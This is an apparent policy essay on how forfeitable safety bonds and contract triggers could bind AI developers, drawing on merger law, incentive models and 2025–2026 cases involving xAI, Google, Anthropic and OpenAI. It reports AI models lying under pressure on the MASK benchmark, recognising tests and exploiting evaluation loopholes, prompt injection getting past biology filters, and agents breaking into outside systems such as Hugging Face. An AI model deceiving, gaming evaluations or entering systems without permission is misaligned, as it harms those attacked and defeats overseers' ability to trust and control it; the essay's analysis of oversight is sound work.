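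Choi and Triantis developed this idea in a 2008 article about "best efforts" promises and applied it to mergers in 2010. In their main example, a buyer is willing to pay $100 million for a company that the seller will run until the sale closes. If the seller spends $40 million on keeping customers and staff, the company is worth $100 million to the buyer. Otherwise, it is worth $50 million to the buyer and $40 million to the seller. Spending $40 million to preserve $50 million of value is worthwhile, so the contract should encourage it. Both parties can see whether the company has lost value, but a loss is harder to prove.

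Suppose they make the sale depend on a free measure, such as reported earnings, that is right 75% of the time. If the measure is low, the buyer can leave. A seller that looks after the company ends up with $60 million, the price less its spending, because even when the measure is wrongly low, the buyer has no reason to leave a deal that is worth the price. If the seller neglects the company, the measure is low 75% of the time, and the parties renegotiate the price to $50 million. The other 25% of the time, the measure is wrongly high and the seller collects the full $100 million. A neglectful seller therefore gets $62.5 million on average, slightly more than one that looks after the company.

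Now suppose the buyer may leave if there has been a "material adverse change", that a trial over this phrase costs each side $25 million, and that the court is right only 60% of the time. A seller that has neglected the company must sue to force the sale at $100 million. Winning would gain it $60 million compared with keeping a company worth $40 million. With a 40% chance of winning, a lawsuit is worth $24 million on average and costs $25 million, so the seller accepts $50 million instead. That is less than the $60 million it would have made by looking after the company. The seller therefore looks after the company and nobody goes to court, even though this clause looks worse in every respect.

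The result holds only if legal costs fall within a certain range. In Choi and Triantis's example, a claimant stands to gain $60 and wins 60% of the time if its claim is good and 40% if it is bad. A good claim is then worth $36 on average and a bad one $24. If suing costs $30, the claimant sues only when its claim is good. If suing costs less than $24, it sues either way, and above $36 it never sues. A contract can change this range. For example, if the contract makes the loser pay both sides' costs, a cost of $21 per side is enough to deter a bad claim.

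The filter could greatly strengthen a safeguards clause backed by the deposit. In the earlier example, a developer would forfeit the deposit with probability 0.6 if its safeguards were poor and 0.3 if they were good, so the deterrent was $30 million. Suppose these are the odds once somebody has sued, that the claimant knows how good the safeguards are, and that it would receive the whole $100 million. If suing costs the claimant $40 million, it sues only when the safeguards are poor, because it can then expect to win $60 million, compared with $30 million when they are good. A developer with good safeguards therefore loses nothing, and the deterrent rises to $60 million.

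To bring the cost within a charity's reach, the contract could pay the claimant only $10 million of a forfeited deposit and send the rest elsewhere. Costs between $3 million and $6 million would then be enough to filter the claims, and the developer would still stand to lose $100 million. (It would also still have $100 million worth of reasons to make the lawsuit expensive.)

The argument depends on several conditions. Rulings must be correlated with the truth, since a coin toss would make good and bad claims equally valuable. The claimant must pay before it knows the ruling, and the cost must be in proportion to what it can win. It must also know more than the court does about whether its claim is good. A claimant that thinks poor and good safeguards are equally likely would put its chance of winning at 45% in every case. Depending on the cost, it would always sue or never sue, so the cost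 would not separate good claims from bad ones.

Settlements can also undermine the filter, because a claimant with a bad case may sue in the hope of getting one. When Choi and Triantis assume that only the seller knows the company's condition, the buyer has to reject 95% of settlement offers to deter sellers with bad claims from suing. The vague clause still does better in that example, with an average loss of $11.3 million against $11.88 million with the free measure, but somewhat higher legal costs would reverse the order.

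The argument supports making breaches expensive to prove, which doesn't require vague terms. Choi and Triantis acknowledge that a precise term would serve as well if proving a breach required enough costly evidence. A promise never to train on certain data would be such a term. They set out to show only that vague terms can work better than cheap proxies, and they don't compare vague terms with other solutions.

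### Material adverse change clauses

Merger contracts offer the best real-world test of these ideas, because the parties have good lawyers and a lot of money at stake. A material adverse change clause lets the buyer withdraw if the company it is buying deteriorates badly between signing and closing. Choi and Triantis cite an American Bar Association study in which 97% of the deals, all announced in 2008, gave the buyer this right. Most clauses exclude general economic trouble unless it hits the company unusually hard, so they mainly cover what the seller could control or knew about.

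Delaware courts, which decide many of the important American merger disputes, have made it hard for buyers to back out of a deal. In 2001, Tyson Foods tried to back out of buying the meat company IBP after IBP's quarterly earnings had fallen by 64% from the year before. The court ordered Tyson to complete the purchase. A "short-term hiccup in earnings" wasn't enough, because the change had to threaten the company's earning power over a period that would matter to a long-term owner. When Hexion tried to leave its $10.6 billion purchase of Huntsman in 2008, the court held that the buyer had to prove such a change, and it ruled against Hexion. Huntsman's earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization had fallen by 3% in a year, and forecasts showed a further fall of 7%.

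When Choi and Triantis wrote in 2010, no buyer had yet persuaded a Delaware court that a material adverse change had occurred. Lawyers had repeatedly recommended numerical thresholds, such as the loss of a customer that accounts for 20% of sales, but few deals adopted them. In a Texas case, one of the few American cases that a buyer had won, the contract did set a threshold, counting any loss of $50,000 or more.

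The first Delaware win came in October 2018, in *Akorn v. Fresenius*. Fresenius, a German health-care group, had agreed to buy the American drug maker Akorn for about $4.3 billion. Akorn's earnings then collapsed and stayed low for a year. After anonymous letters alleged that Akorn had broken regulatory requirements, Fresenius used its right under the contract to investigate and found serious problems with the integrity of Akorn's laboratory data. The court let Fresenius terminate the deal, and the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the decision that December.

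The clauses remained hard to use after *Akorn*. In *Snow Phipps v. KCAKE*, in 2021, sales at a supplier of cake decorations had dropped sharply at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic and then recovered, and the court ordered the buyer to complete the purchase. In *AB Stable v. MAPS Hotels*, in 2020, the buyer of a group of luxury hotels also failed to show a material adverse change, because the contract excluded calamities. But the court let the buyer withdraw because the seller had promised to run the hotels in line with past practice, and broke that promise by closing some of them and cutting staff. Past practice gave the court something definite to compare the seller's conduct with.

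This record supports standards up to a point. *Akorn* shows that an outsider can prove a failure inside a company's laboratories. The earlier decisions also made the phrase more precise, since after 2001 it was clear that one bad quarter was unlikely to be enough. But if courts read "adequate safeguards" just as cautiously, only the worst developers would forfeit. If a developer with mediocre safeguards had a 5% chance of losing its $100 million, and one with good safeguards had a 1% chance, the deterrent would be a difference of only $4 million in expected losses.

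The small number of wins may make the clauses look weaker than they are. In Choi and Triantis's main example, a vague clause works without any trial, and real buyers have won concessions without a judgment. In 2007 Lone Star agreed to pay $15.10 a share for the lender Accredited Home Lenders, whose auditors later doubted that it could stay in business. Lone Star invoked its clause, and the parties settled at $11.75. Such settlements don't show whether the buyer had a good claim, since a seller may settle even a weak one for fear of losing.

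### Who would sue

The comparison with mergers is weakest on who would bring a claim. Fresenius had billions of dollars at stake, a contractual right to inspect Akorn, and advisers who could interpret what it found. If it had done nothing, it would have ended up owning a damaged company. A safety bond may have no comparable injured party. If a developer keeps poor safeguards and nothing goes wrong, nobody suffers a noticeable loss. The people at risk are the general public, who aren't parties to the contract and mostly don't know it exists.

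The recipient of the deposit has a financial reason to sue whether or not the developer kept its promise. A merger buyer usually wants a sound company at the agreed price, so the careful seller in the Choi and Triantis example never needs a court. But a research fund would welcome $100 million from a careful developer as much as from a careless one. Only legal costs and the chance of losing would hold it back, and if the fund doesn't know what happened inside the company, these would deter good claims as much as bad ones.

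A recipient could also be too reluctant to sue. A safety fund may depend on developers for access to their models, and its staff may hope to work for those developers. The developer's employees know the most about its safeguards, but they usually have no right to claim the deposit. In *Akorn*, whistleblowers could write to a party that wanted the information, could demand the records and could afford a trial. A contract that relies on "adequate safeguards" would have to name a party like that and fund its work.

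## What checkable triggers leave uncovered

A claimant doesn't have to be rich or well connected to enforce a missed-deadline clause, but the clause covers very little. A developer can satisfy every checkable trigger in its contract and still have a badly protected model. A required report may arrive on time but describe weak safeguards, or the developer may have taken people off the safeguards to write it. The developer may also release something that falls just outside a definition or just under a limit, or cause a kind of harm that nobody foresaw when drafting the contract. Developers also have a say in which promises they back with money, and they have good reason to pick the ones they would keep anyway.

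### Weak safeguards, reported on time

In August 2025 xAI released a model for writing software. According to xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), its dishonesty rate was 71.9% on a benchmark called MASK. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) is designed to separate honesty from accuracy, since a model that gives a false answer may not know the right one. The tester puts the model in a situation that rewards a false answer, then asks it separately, without that pressure, what is true. An answer given under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says without pressure.

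xAI published this result promptly, so a trigger for late or missing test results would not have fired. Publication did have some effect, because critics noticed the figure, but xAI released the model all the same.

A drafter could tie the deposit to the result instead. Six days before the date on the card, xAI (2025) had adopted a limit of this kind in its risk management framework, which required a dishonesty rate of "less than 1 out of 2 on MASK" for deployment. A trigger based on that limit tests the model's behavior more directly than a publication date does, but it is only as good as the benchmark. A critic on the forum LessWrong objected, in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk", the risk of disaster from a model that pursues goals its developers did not intend. That seems a little strong, because a model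 that lies under pressure is harder to supervise. But the limit is undemanding, since a model that lies on 499 questions out of 1,000 would pass.

A good test score may also fail to carry over to ordinary use. A trigger can require a low dishonesty rate in a test, but the public cares about the rate outside it. In the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that models now more often distinguish tests from real deployment and exploit loopholes in evaluations. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that in 9% of the company's audit scenarios, one of its models stated that it was being tested. xAI adds that this doesn't rule out awareness that the model leaves unstated.

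### Effort that moves to the report

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, studied jobs with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Paying for the measured tasks can draw effort away from the rest. Rasmusen (2001), in *Explaining Incomplete Contracts as the Result of Contract-Reading Costs*, gives the example of a salesman who must work 40 hours a week and is paid more the more he sells. His employer can't observe how long he spends helping other salesmen, so he spends no time on it, and the employer might do better not to tie his pay to sales at all.

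For a developer, suppose the two tasks are reporting, *r*, and safeguards, *s*. Each unit of effort on either earns the company 10, perhaps through its customers' trust. The cost of the effort is:

*cost = (r² + s² + 2krs) / 2*

The number *k* describes how the tasks affect each other. If *k* is positive, the tasks compete, so work on one makes the other more expensive, for instance because the same few people do both. If *k* is negative, they support each other. The developer adds effort to each task until the next unit costs as much as it earns. The next unit of reporting costs *r + ks* and the next unit of safeguards costs *s + kr*, so without a bond both expressions equal 10. A bond that adds 5 per unit of reporting raises the first to 15 and leaves the second at 10. Solving the two equations gives the results below. The last column counts a unit of safeguards as worth three units of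 reporting.

| | Reporting | Safeguards | Total safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks compete (k = 0.5), no bond | 6.7 | 6.7 | 26.7 |
| Tasks compete, with bond | 13.3 | 3.3 | 23.3 |
| Tasks support each other (k = −0.5), no bond | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| Tasks support each other, with bond | 26.7 | 23.3 | 96.7 |

When the tasks compete, the bond doubles reporting and halves safeguards, and total safety falls. When they support each other, reporting and safeguards both rise. More generally, each extra unit of reporting changes safeguards by −*k* units. Because a unit of safeguards is worth three times as much as a unit of reporting, the bond reduces total safety whenever *k* is above one third. Above that level, a stronger bond reduces it further. If the bond added 10 per unit of reporting instead of 5, the developer with competing tasks would put no effort into safeguards.

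A missed-deadline clause does less harm than this model suggests, because it sets a minimum and doesn't reward the developer for exceeding it. Suppose the contract requires 8 units of reporting and the deposit is large enough to make the developer comply. With *k* at 0.5, safeguards fall from 6.7 to 6, and total safety falls only from 26.7 to 26. A clause that demands a very elaborate report, or one that rewards a better score without limit, is a greater concern for drafters.

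The sign of *k* in AI work seems to depend on how much time a company has. In the last two weeks before a release, the tasks probably compete, because the same engineers must understand the safeguards and explain them, and the company can't hire more in time. Over a year it can, and some of the work then serves both purposes. For example, xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that, while testing that model, the company discovered it had run only the English prompts in earlier rounds, although its set of harmful requests covers six languages. Preparing one set of published results had thus exposed a fault in the previous ones. xAI also says that it added filters for restricted biological and chemical knowledge in response to its test results.

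These examples favour a negative *k*, but in both the benefit came from testing. Engineers learn much less from turning finished results into a public document, with a legal review and a summary for journalists. I suspect that reporting supports safeguards when the contract requires tests that the developer would otherwise skip, and competes mildly with them when it only requires more writing. Nobody seems to have measured this. A drafter can easily reduce the risk by setting the deadline some months away from the developer's usual launches.

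George Baker (1992) argued in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* that a measure can move with the goal in ordinary times and still be a bad thing to pay for, because the actions that improve the measure may not serve the goal. A test score can often rise for reasons that have little to do with safety.

xAI's later results show how this could happen. In April 2026 the company reported a MASK dishonesty rate of 27% for Grok 4.20, against 43% for Grok 4, and suggested that the improvement might come from better instruction-following. In the same document, xAI reported a side effect of the model's closer obedience to system prompts, the standing instructions that a business gives a model before users talk to it. When such prompts encouraged misuse, the model went along in 32% of cases, compared with 16% for Grok 4. If xAI's suggestion is right, much the same change lowered the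 dishonesty rate and made the model easier to turn to bad ends. A deposit that depended on MASK alone would have rewarded it. No deposit was involved, of course, and xAI disclosed both figures.

### Just outside the rule

The coding model's 71.9% was far above xAI's new limit of 50%. According to Gallagher in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, xAI justified the release by arguing that the limit did not apply to a coding model. In the model card, xAI wrote that it had built the model for coding and did not expect wide use as a general assistant, so the result did not "currently pose serious concerns", but it did not mention the limit. It also wrote that it ran the test because people can use the model for general chat.

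If xAI had staked a deposit on the limit alone, it would have lost the money, because 71.9 is more than 50 regardless of the model's purpose. But in the closing section of its framework, on deployment decisions, xAI allows that for some "type of release" the expected benefits may outweigh the risks that a benchmark identifies. If the contract had included that sentence, the numerical limit would have worked as a standard, because an adjudicator would have had to weigh the benefits of a coding assistant against the dangers of its dishonesty.

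A later release, Grok 4.1, narrowly passed. In November 2025, xAI reported dishonesty rates of 49% and 46% for the model's two versions. (Gallagher mistakenly calls the 49% an honesty rate.) Both rates were worse than Grok 4's 43%, so xAI's results worsened by up to six percentage points without consequence. The benchmark has 1,000 questions, so about ten more dishonest answers would have brought the higher rate to the limit. If we treat the questions as a random sample, the standard error is about 1.6 points, so chance alone could have decided whether the release passed.

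xAI's score of 49% could have fallen just under the limit by chance, so it doesn't prove that xAI aimed for it. But a developer that would lose money by exceeding the limit would have a reason to aim just below it, for example by testing several near-finished versions and releasing whichever passed. A loss that rose gradually from a dishonesty rate of 40%, like the daily charge for a late report, would weaken that incentive.

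xAI obtained the 27% for Grok 4.20 on a "modified version" of MASK. The company doesn't describe the modification, and it compares the result with the same 43% it had published earlier for Grok 4. The change may have been trivial, but if a contract named MASK without specifying the version, an adjudicator would have to decide whether it was.

xAI's other numerical limit has a looser edge. To deploy a system, the company required it to answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The filter on Grok 4.1 missed 3% of plain biology questions, which looks like a pass. With prompt injection, where the person asking adds text meant to get round the filter, it missed 20%. The framework leaves open whether such questions count. (The model may also refuse some of the questions that the filter lets through, so these percentages are not quite the answer rate that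 xAI limited.) Real attackers would hardly restrict themselves to plain questions, and a drafter who forgot to mention the others would have let the developer off.

Google's case depended on how its commitment was worded. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) commits the company to reassessing risks when a later version of a model has "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". This is sensible because a large enough change may undermine the earlier grounds for calling the risks acceptable. On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on hard problems. Gallagher reports that the updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

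Most people would call that a material increase. When asked whether it had published new risk evaluations, Google first replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro model, so that model's evaluations applied. It later added that it had run "additional safety evaluations" which confirmed that the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a model card, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. The timing makes this plausible but doesn't prove it.

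Google did not clearly break its commitment. The framework lets Google decide from its own evaluations whether an increase is material, and skip steps where an earlier assessment is "still appropriate". The sentence about later versions commits Google to conduct an assessment but not to publish it, so the additional evaluations may have been all that Google promised. A score on abstract puzzles is also weak evidence of capabilities in weapons or hacking. *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026) reports a slightly more relevant result, gold-medal performance on the theory problems of the 2025 International Chemistry Olympiad.

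A contract could replace "material" with a number. It might require a new published assessment for any service that scores ten points higher on ARC-AGI-2 than the last one the developer assessed. Deep Think's gain of 53.5 points would have met that condition. Because the clause refers to services, it would also avoid arguments about whether a mode is a new model. Measuring from the last assessed service would stop a developer from avoiding assessment by splitting a large improvement into several nine-point updates. However, performance on the benchmark's puzzles would still be a poor guide to danger. Google's April 2026 update to its framework introduced "material capability change assessments", but *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research centre GovAI, found that the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

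The developer's own judgment is under the most strain when a model is near a threshold that would have serious consequences for the developer. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, has said that the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, although he doesn't think this led Anthropic to make unreasonable calls. A $100 million deposit would add to that pressure if the developer ran the test that determines whether the deposit is forfeited.

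### The promises developers choose to back

The California law SB 53 comes closer to a forfeitable commitment than any summit pledge. It requires frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and a violation can cost up to $1 million. Each company writes its own framework, so the law gives a rough idea of what developers might do if they wrote their own triggers.

Anthropic had endorsed SB 53. Shortly before it took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy out of that framework. Gallagher describes the new document as much thinner, with tiers of risk but no binding protections attached to them. Anthropic said then that the compliance framework would serve for SB 53 and other regulation. The older policy would remain voluntary and express what the company thinks best practice should be, including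 where that goes beyond or differs from the law.

This has some merit, because a company that can be fined for every sentence will write fewer ambitious ones, and a voluntary policy can explore ideas that are too uncertain to enforce. But as a sceptic about bonds would predict, the more detailed promises stayed where breaking them carried no fine, and the promises that did carry one were easier to keep. The maximum fine was $1 million, a small sum for Anthropic. A fine a hundred times larger would presumably make a company word its promises even more carefully.

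GovAI's reviewer notes that OpenAI also published a separate framework for compliance, which the reviewer considers unnecessary, and that Google apparently did not. xAI (2025) took the riskier course that December by keeping both of its numerical limits in the framework it wrote for the California law. xAI (2026) dropped both limits in the framework that took effect on 30 June 2026, and the final decision now reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence".

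Developers choose which commitments to sign, and this limits what even a very effective trigger can achieve. Suppose a developer would gain $5 million in goodwill from signing any one of four commitments, and keeping them would cost it nothing, $1 million, $20 million and $60 million on top of what it already plans to do. A deterrent of $97 million would make it keep all four if it had signed them, but it signs only the two cheapest because each of the others would cost more than the goodwill is worth. The deterrent measures how strongly a commitment binds a developer that has signed it, not how much the commitment changes what the developer does. Here, the two signed commitments lead to only $1 million worth of changes. The developer would sign the third only if somebody made signing worth more than $20 million, perhaps through cheaper insurance or a condition in a large customer's contract.

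Promises that are easy to keep can still be informative. If most developers would willingly stake money on publishing their safety tests and one refuses, customers learn something about the one that refuses but little about those that sign.

### Five triggers and three incidents

The incidents of summer 2026 provide a rough test of how much checkable triggers would catch. A careful drafter might have written these five at the start of that year: the developer publishes its risk report late, releases a model without an outside evaluation, gives late notice of a serious incident, changes its safety framework without announcing it, or releases a model that exceeds a benchmark limit. No published study appears to have tried this test, and the verdicts below are the author's own.

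OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during evaluations dating back to April. In September OpenAI disclosed that agents had probed US government sites over the summer. The remaining incident, the access to a portal of Medicare (the American public health insurance programme for older people), belongs with these cases.

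| Trigger | Hugging Face | Anthropic's disclosures | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late risk report | No | No | No |
| Missing outside evaluation | No | No | No |
| Late incident notice | Depends on the clock | Depends on the clock | Depends on the clock |
| Unannounced framework change | No | No | No |
| Release above a benchmark limit | No | No | No |

A "no" means that nothing public about the incident would have set off the trigger, though the developer could have set it off that month for an unrelated reason, such as a late report. Four of the triggers concern documents or releases. The break-in at Hugging Face and the breaches that Anthropic disclosed happened during evaluations, so they could have occurred even if the developer had every document in order and had released nothing. Stricter demands for evaluation might have led to more tests like these, though they might also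 have led to safer ones.

Only the notice trigger could have fired, and whether it did depends on when the notice period starts. If the developer has fifteen days from the event, Anthropic was far too late, because it disclosed the earliest breaches at least three months after they happened. If the fifteen days start when the developer finds out, Anthropic's internal records would show whether it was late. Under this second reading, OpenAI had until 4 August to give notice in the Hugging Face case. A short public statement in July would have met that deadline, but the full technical report, published on 26 August, would have missed it. For the Medicare portal, the gap between summer and September means that notice could have been on time or late.

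A reporting deadline that starts with the event is easier for outsiders to check, but it penalises a developer for failing to report something it hasn't noticed. A deadline that starts with discovery is fairer, but it gives the developer a reason not to look for break-ins. Under either deadline, the developer would lose its money only for reporting a break-in late, not for the break-in itself.

California's definition of catastrophic risk, which xAI quotes in its framework for the law, had already named this kind of risk. It covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade their developer's control, but only where a single incident could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. As far as anyone has reported, the harm over the summer was far below that scale, so a trigger that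 required harm that severe would not have been met.

The table is limited evidence because its fifteen cells cover only three incidents, which come from two companies and all involve agents getting into other people's computers. It also omits disasters that a published test result helped to prevent. A different drafter might have chosen better triggers. With hindsight, one would add a sixth trigger that forfeits the deposit if the developer's model enters an outside organisation's systems without permission.

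That trigger would be reasonably easy to check because the victim has its own records, but the victim may not know whose model was responsible. Hugging Face reported an attack, and four days later OpenAI traced it to its own agents. Anthropic's breaches became public because Anthropic disclosed them. As with Anthropic's late evaluations, a full forfeit would penalise disclosure, so the clause would have to take much less from a developer that reports itself than from one that someone else catches.

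## Whether "adequate safeguards" can be judged predictably enough to deter

A promise to keep "adequate safeguards" could have covered the break-in at Hugging Face itself, not only when OpenAI reported it. But a developer decides how much to spend on safeguards before it knows what an adjudicator will require. If it can't predict the ruling, it may spend too little or too much.

### How uncertainty changes spending

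Legal economists usually trace this result to *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1986). The two had already worked through the mathematics in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985), which describes two opposing effects. Under a vague standard, a company that takes too little care may escape punishment, which weakens its incentive to take care. But each extra bit of care also makes punishment less likely, which gives the company a reason to do more than the law will probably require.

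Suppose a developer spends *x* million dollars on safeguards, and an adjudicator later settles on a required amount. If *x* is lower, the developer loses its $100 million bond. The developer doesn't know the required amount in advance, but thinks it follows a bell curve centred on $50 million. In millions of dollars, it wants to minimize:

*expected cost = x + 100 × (chance that the required amount is above x)*

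If the developer knows that the requirement is exactly $50 million, it spends that and keeps the bond. If the requirement is instead uncertain, with a mean of $50 million and a standard deviation of $10 million, it has about a two-thirds chance of lying between $40 million and $60 million. A developer that still spends $50 million will lose the bond half the time. Spending one more million cuts the chance of losing by about four percentage points, which reduces the expected loss by $4 million. Each further million reduces it by less, and the developer stops at $66.6 million, where spending another million would reduce the expected loss by only $1 million.

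With a standard deviation of $20 million, the first million spent above $50 million cuts the chance of losing the bond by only two percentage points, but the benefit of each further million also falls more slowly, so the developer spends $73.5 million. With a standard deviation of $35 million, the developer spends nothing and will probably lose its bond. An extra million is worth more than it costs only when spending is between about $32 million and $68 million, and the gains in that range are too small to make up for the losses on the first $32 million. Stopping at $68 million would give an expected cost of $98.4 million, compared with $92.3 million for spending nothing.

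| Standard deviation | Spending on safeguards | Chance of losing the bond | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50 million | 0% | $50 million |
| $10 million | $66.6 million | 5% | $71.4 million |
| $20 million | $73.5 million | 12% | $85.5 million |
| $35 million | 0 | 92% | $92.3 million |

The switch to spending nothing comes at a standard deviation just above $30 million. (The 8% chance of keeping the bond in the last row exists only because a bell curve this wide allows the required amount to be negative. If we rule that out, spending nothing costs $100 million and the best alternative costs $100.7 million, so the developer still spends nothing, but only just.)

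A slightly larger bond would restore the developer's spending. At $110 million, with the same wide uncertainty, it would spend more than $73 million. Persuading the developer to sign would be harder, because its expected cost rises with the uncertainty in every row of the table. Baker and Raskolnikov argue in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* that more uncertainty may move a company's effort slightly up or down, but clearly makes the company worse off. They find it unsurprising that large companies accept less favourable rules if the rules are clear. According to a summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2017), the harm arises when bigger departures from the law are more likely to bring enforcement, as they are here.

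Reducing the bond doesn't fix the overspending. Calfee and Craswell's formula for the best fixed fine divides the harm from slightly more carelessness by the resulting increase in the chance of punishment. With a standard deviation of $10 million, the formula gives a bond of $25 million, and a developer would rather lose that than spend $50 million to protect it. No bond produces spending of exactly $50 million in this example. If the bond is below about $70 million, the developer spends nothing, and if it is larger, the developer spends at least $64 million.

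A loss that grows with the shortfall works better. Calfee and Craswell show that a company has no reason to overcomply if the penalty for a slight violation starts near zero, and that dividing the penalty by the chance of punishment then corrects the remaining incentive to undercomply. Suppose the developer loses two dollars for every dollar by which it falls short, and the bond is large enough to cover any shortfall. At $50 million, spending another $1 million has a 50% chance of saving $2 million, so the expected saving equals the cost. The developer therefore spends $50 million however wide the bell curve is. But the adjudicator must now estimate the shortfall in dollars, which is harder than deciding whether the safeguards were adequate.

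The model leaves out a great deal. It treats safeguards as a sum of money, although $60 million spent on the wrong protections could leave an AI system less safe than $20 million spent well. It assumes that someone always brings a claim and that the adjudicator sees exactly what the developer did. It also assumes that the developer gains nothing from its safeguards except a better chance of keeping the bond, and that it can't pay for advice about what the adjudicator is likely to require. *Probabilistic Compliance*, which uses a different theory of legal uncertainty, concludes that less uncertainty tends to increase compliance, while the market for legal advice tends to reduce it over time. Finally, spending above $50 million is wasteful only if $50 million was the right amount. If adjudicators tend to ask for too little, the public may welcome the extra spending.

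Still, the example shows that a vague clause can deter quite well under moderate uncertainty, then suddenly fail as uncertainty grows. How much uncertainty there is in judging "adequate safeguards" is an empirical question, and OpenAI's framework provides a case.

### Two readings of one clause

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), this was the first launch that the company treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level, but treated it that way as a precaution because it couldn't rule out the possibility.

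A table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the risk associated with each level of capability and the safeguards that OpenAI will require. For High capability in cybersecurity, the safeguards include "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for large-scale internal deployment. These protect against a model that deceives its developer or works against it, and they would apply when OpenAI's own staff use the model widely. The safeguards column attaches no further condition, but the risk column describes models that get round OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", meaning the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

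The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the required misalignment safeguards. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the allegation and OpenAI's reply that the group had misread the framework and that the wording was ambiguous. OpenAI pointed to a note in the safety report published with the model, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, which explains that the company meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs together with long-range autonomy. It promised to make this more explicit in future versions. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, responded that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project's side, reports that the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler also found it unambiguous.

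OpenAI's reading has some support. The framework describes the safeguards as specific to the risk, and in that row misalignment safeguards address only the risk tied to autonomy. The ambiguity was also apparent when the framework was new, so OpenAI did not invent it later. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review posted on LessWrong at the time, lists misalignment safeguards among the consequences of High cyber capability and adds "probably". The reviewer, who considers OpenAI very untrustworthy on safety, found it unclear whether long-range autonomy was the deciding capability.

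The critics can point to a second table in the same document, where OpenAI lists, as a "potential response" to long-range autonomy, a misalignment safeguards report for any model with High capability in any tracked category. If autonomy is an unstated condition in the cybersecurity row, that row adds very little to the second table. The framework also accepts a model's lack of autonomy as one way to show that it is safe from misalignment. So under the critics' reading, OpenAI would have had to make a case that the model lacked autonomy, but it wouldn't have had to build protections that a harmless model didn't need.

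That case would have been difficult to make. OpenAI admitted in the safety report that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the rankings for completing tasks autonomously. A claimant would also emphasize that OpenAI applied the cyber safeguards because it was unsure about the model's hacking ability, but did not apply the misalignment safeguards despite being unsure about its autonomy.

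The two sides hardly disagreed about what OpenAI had done. The company had monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and it wrote that such monitoring would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. So OpenAI had probably broken its framework under the critics' reading, but had not under its own. Full access to OpenAI's servers would not have settled the dispute, because an adjudicator would still have had to decide which of two columns in a table applied.

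The clause required either a full set of safeguards or none, so a bell curve describes this kind of uncertainty poorly. Suppose the safeguards cost $50 million and the bond is $100 million. The developer builds them only if it thinks the strict reading has more than a 50% chance of prevailing. If it puts the chance at 30%, doing nothing saves it $50 million and loses it an expected $30 million. A $200 million bond would lower the threshold to 25%. But the developer wrote the clause and may sincerely believe that its own reading is the natural one, in which case even a large bond gives it little reason to act.

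OpenAI kept to its reading. *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, its safety report for a later model, also states that the company had no evidence of long-range autonomy, citing TerminalBench and the limited coherence it had observed in similar models. The dispute reopened in July, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, reportedly operating on their own for days. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026), Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, argued that the models had now plainly shown long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were.

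A second argument began over whether the models had reached "Critical", the level at which OpenAI had promised to halt further development until it had specified suitable safeguards. Calvin, Johnston and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network all thought the models appeared to have reached it, though Johnston conceded that the wording was open to dispute. One way for a model to reach Critical is to exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws used against Hugging Face were severe enough. The other is to carry out a new attack strategy from start to finish against a well-defended target. OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether it thought the models had done either.

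On 18 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, the company named Astra as its first Critical model and still linked to the announcement of the old version. By November its practice had moved towards what the critics wanted. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company now monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools. These later events don't settle what the clause required in February, and no court or regulator appears to have ruled on it.

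### A fine for breaking one's own rules

The Midas Project made its accusation under California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The law requires developers to follow their own frameworks and forbids misleading statements about compliance. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied.

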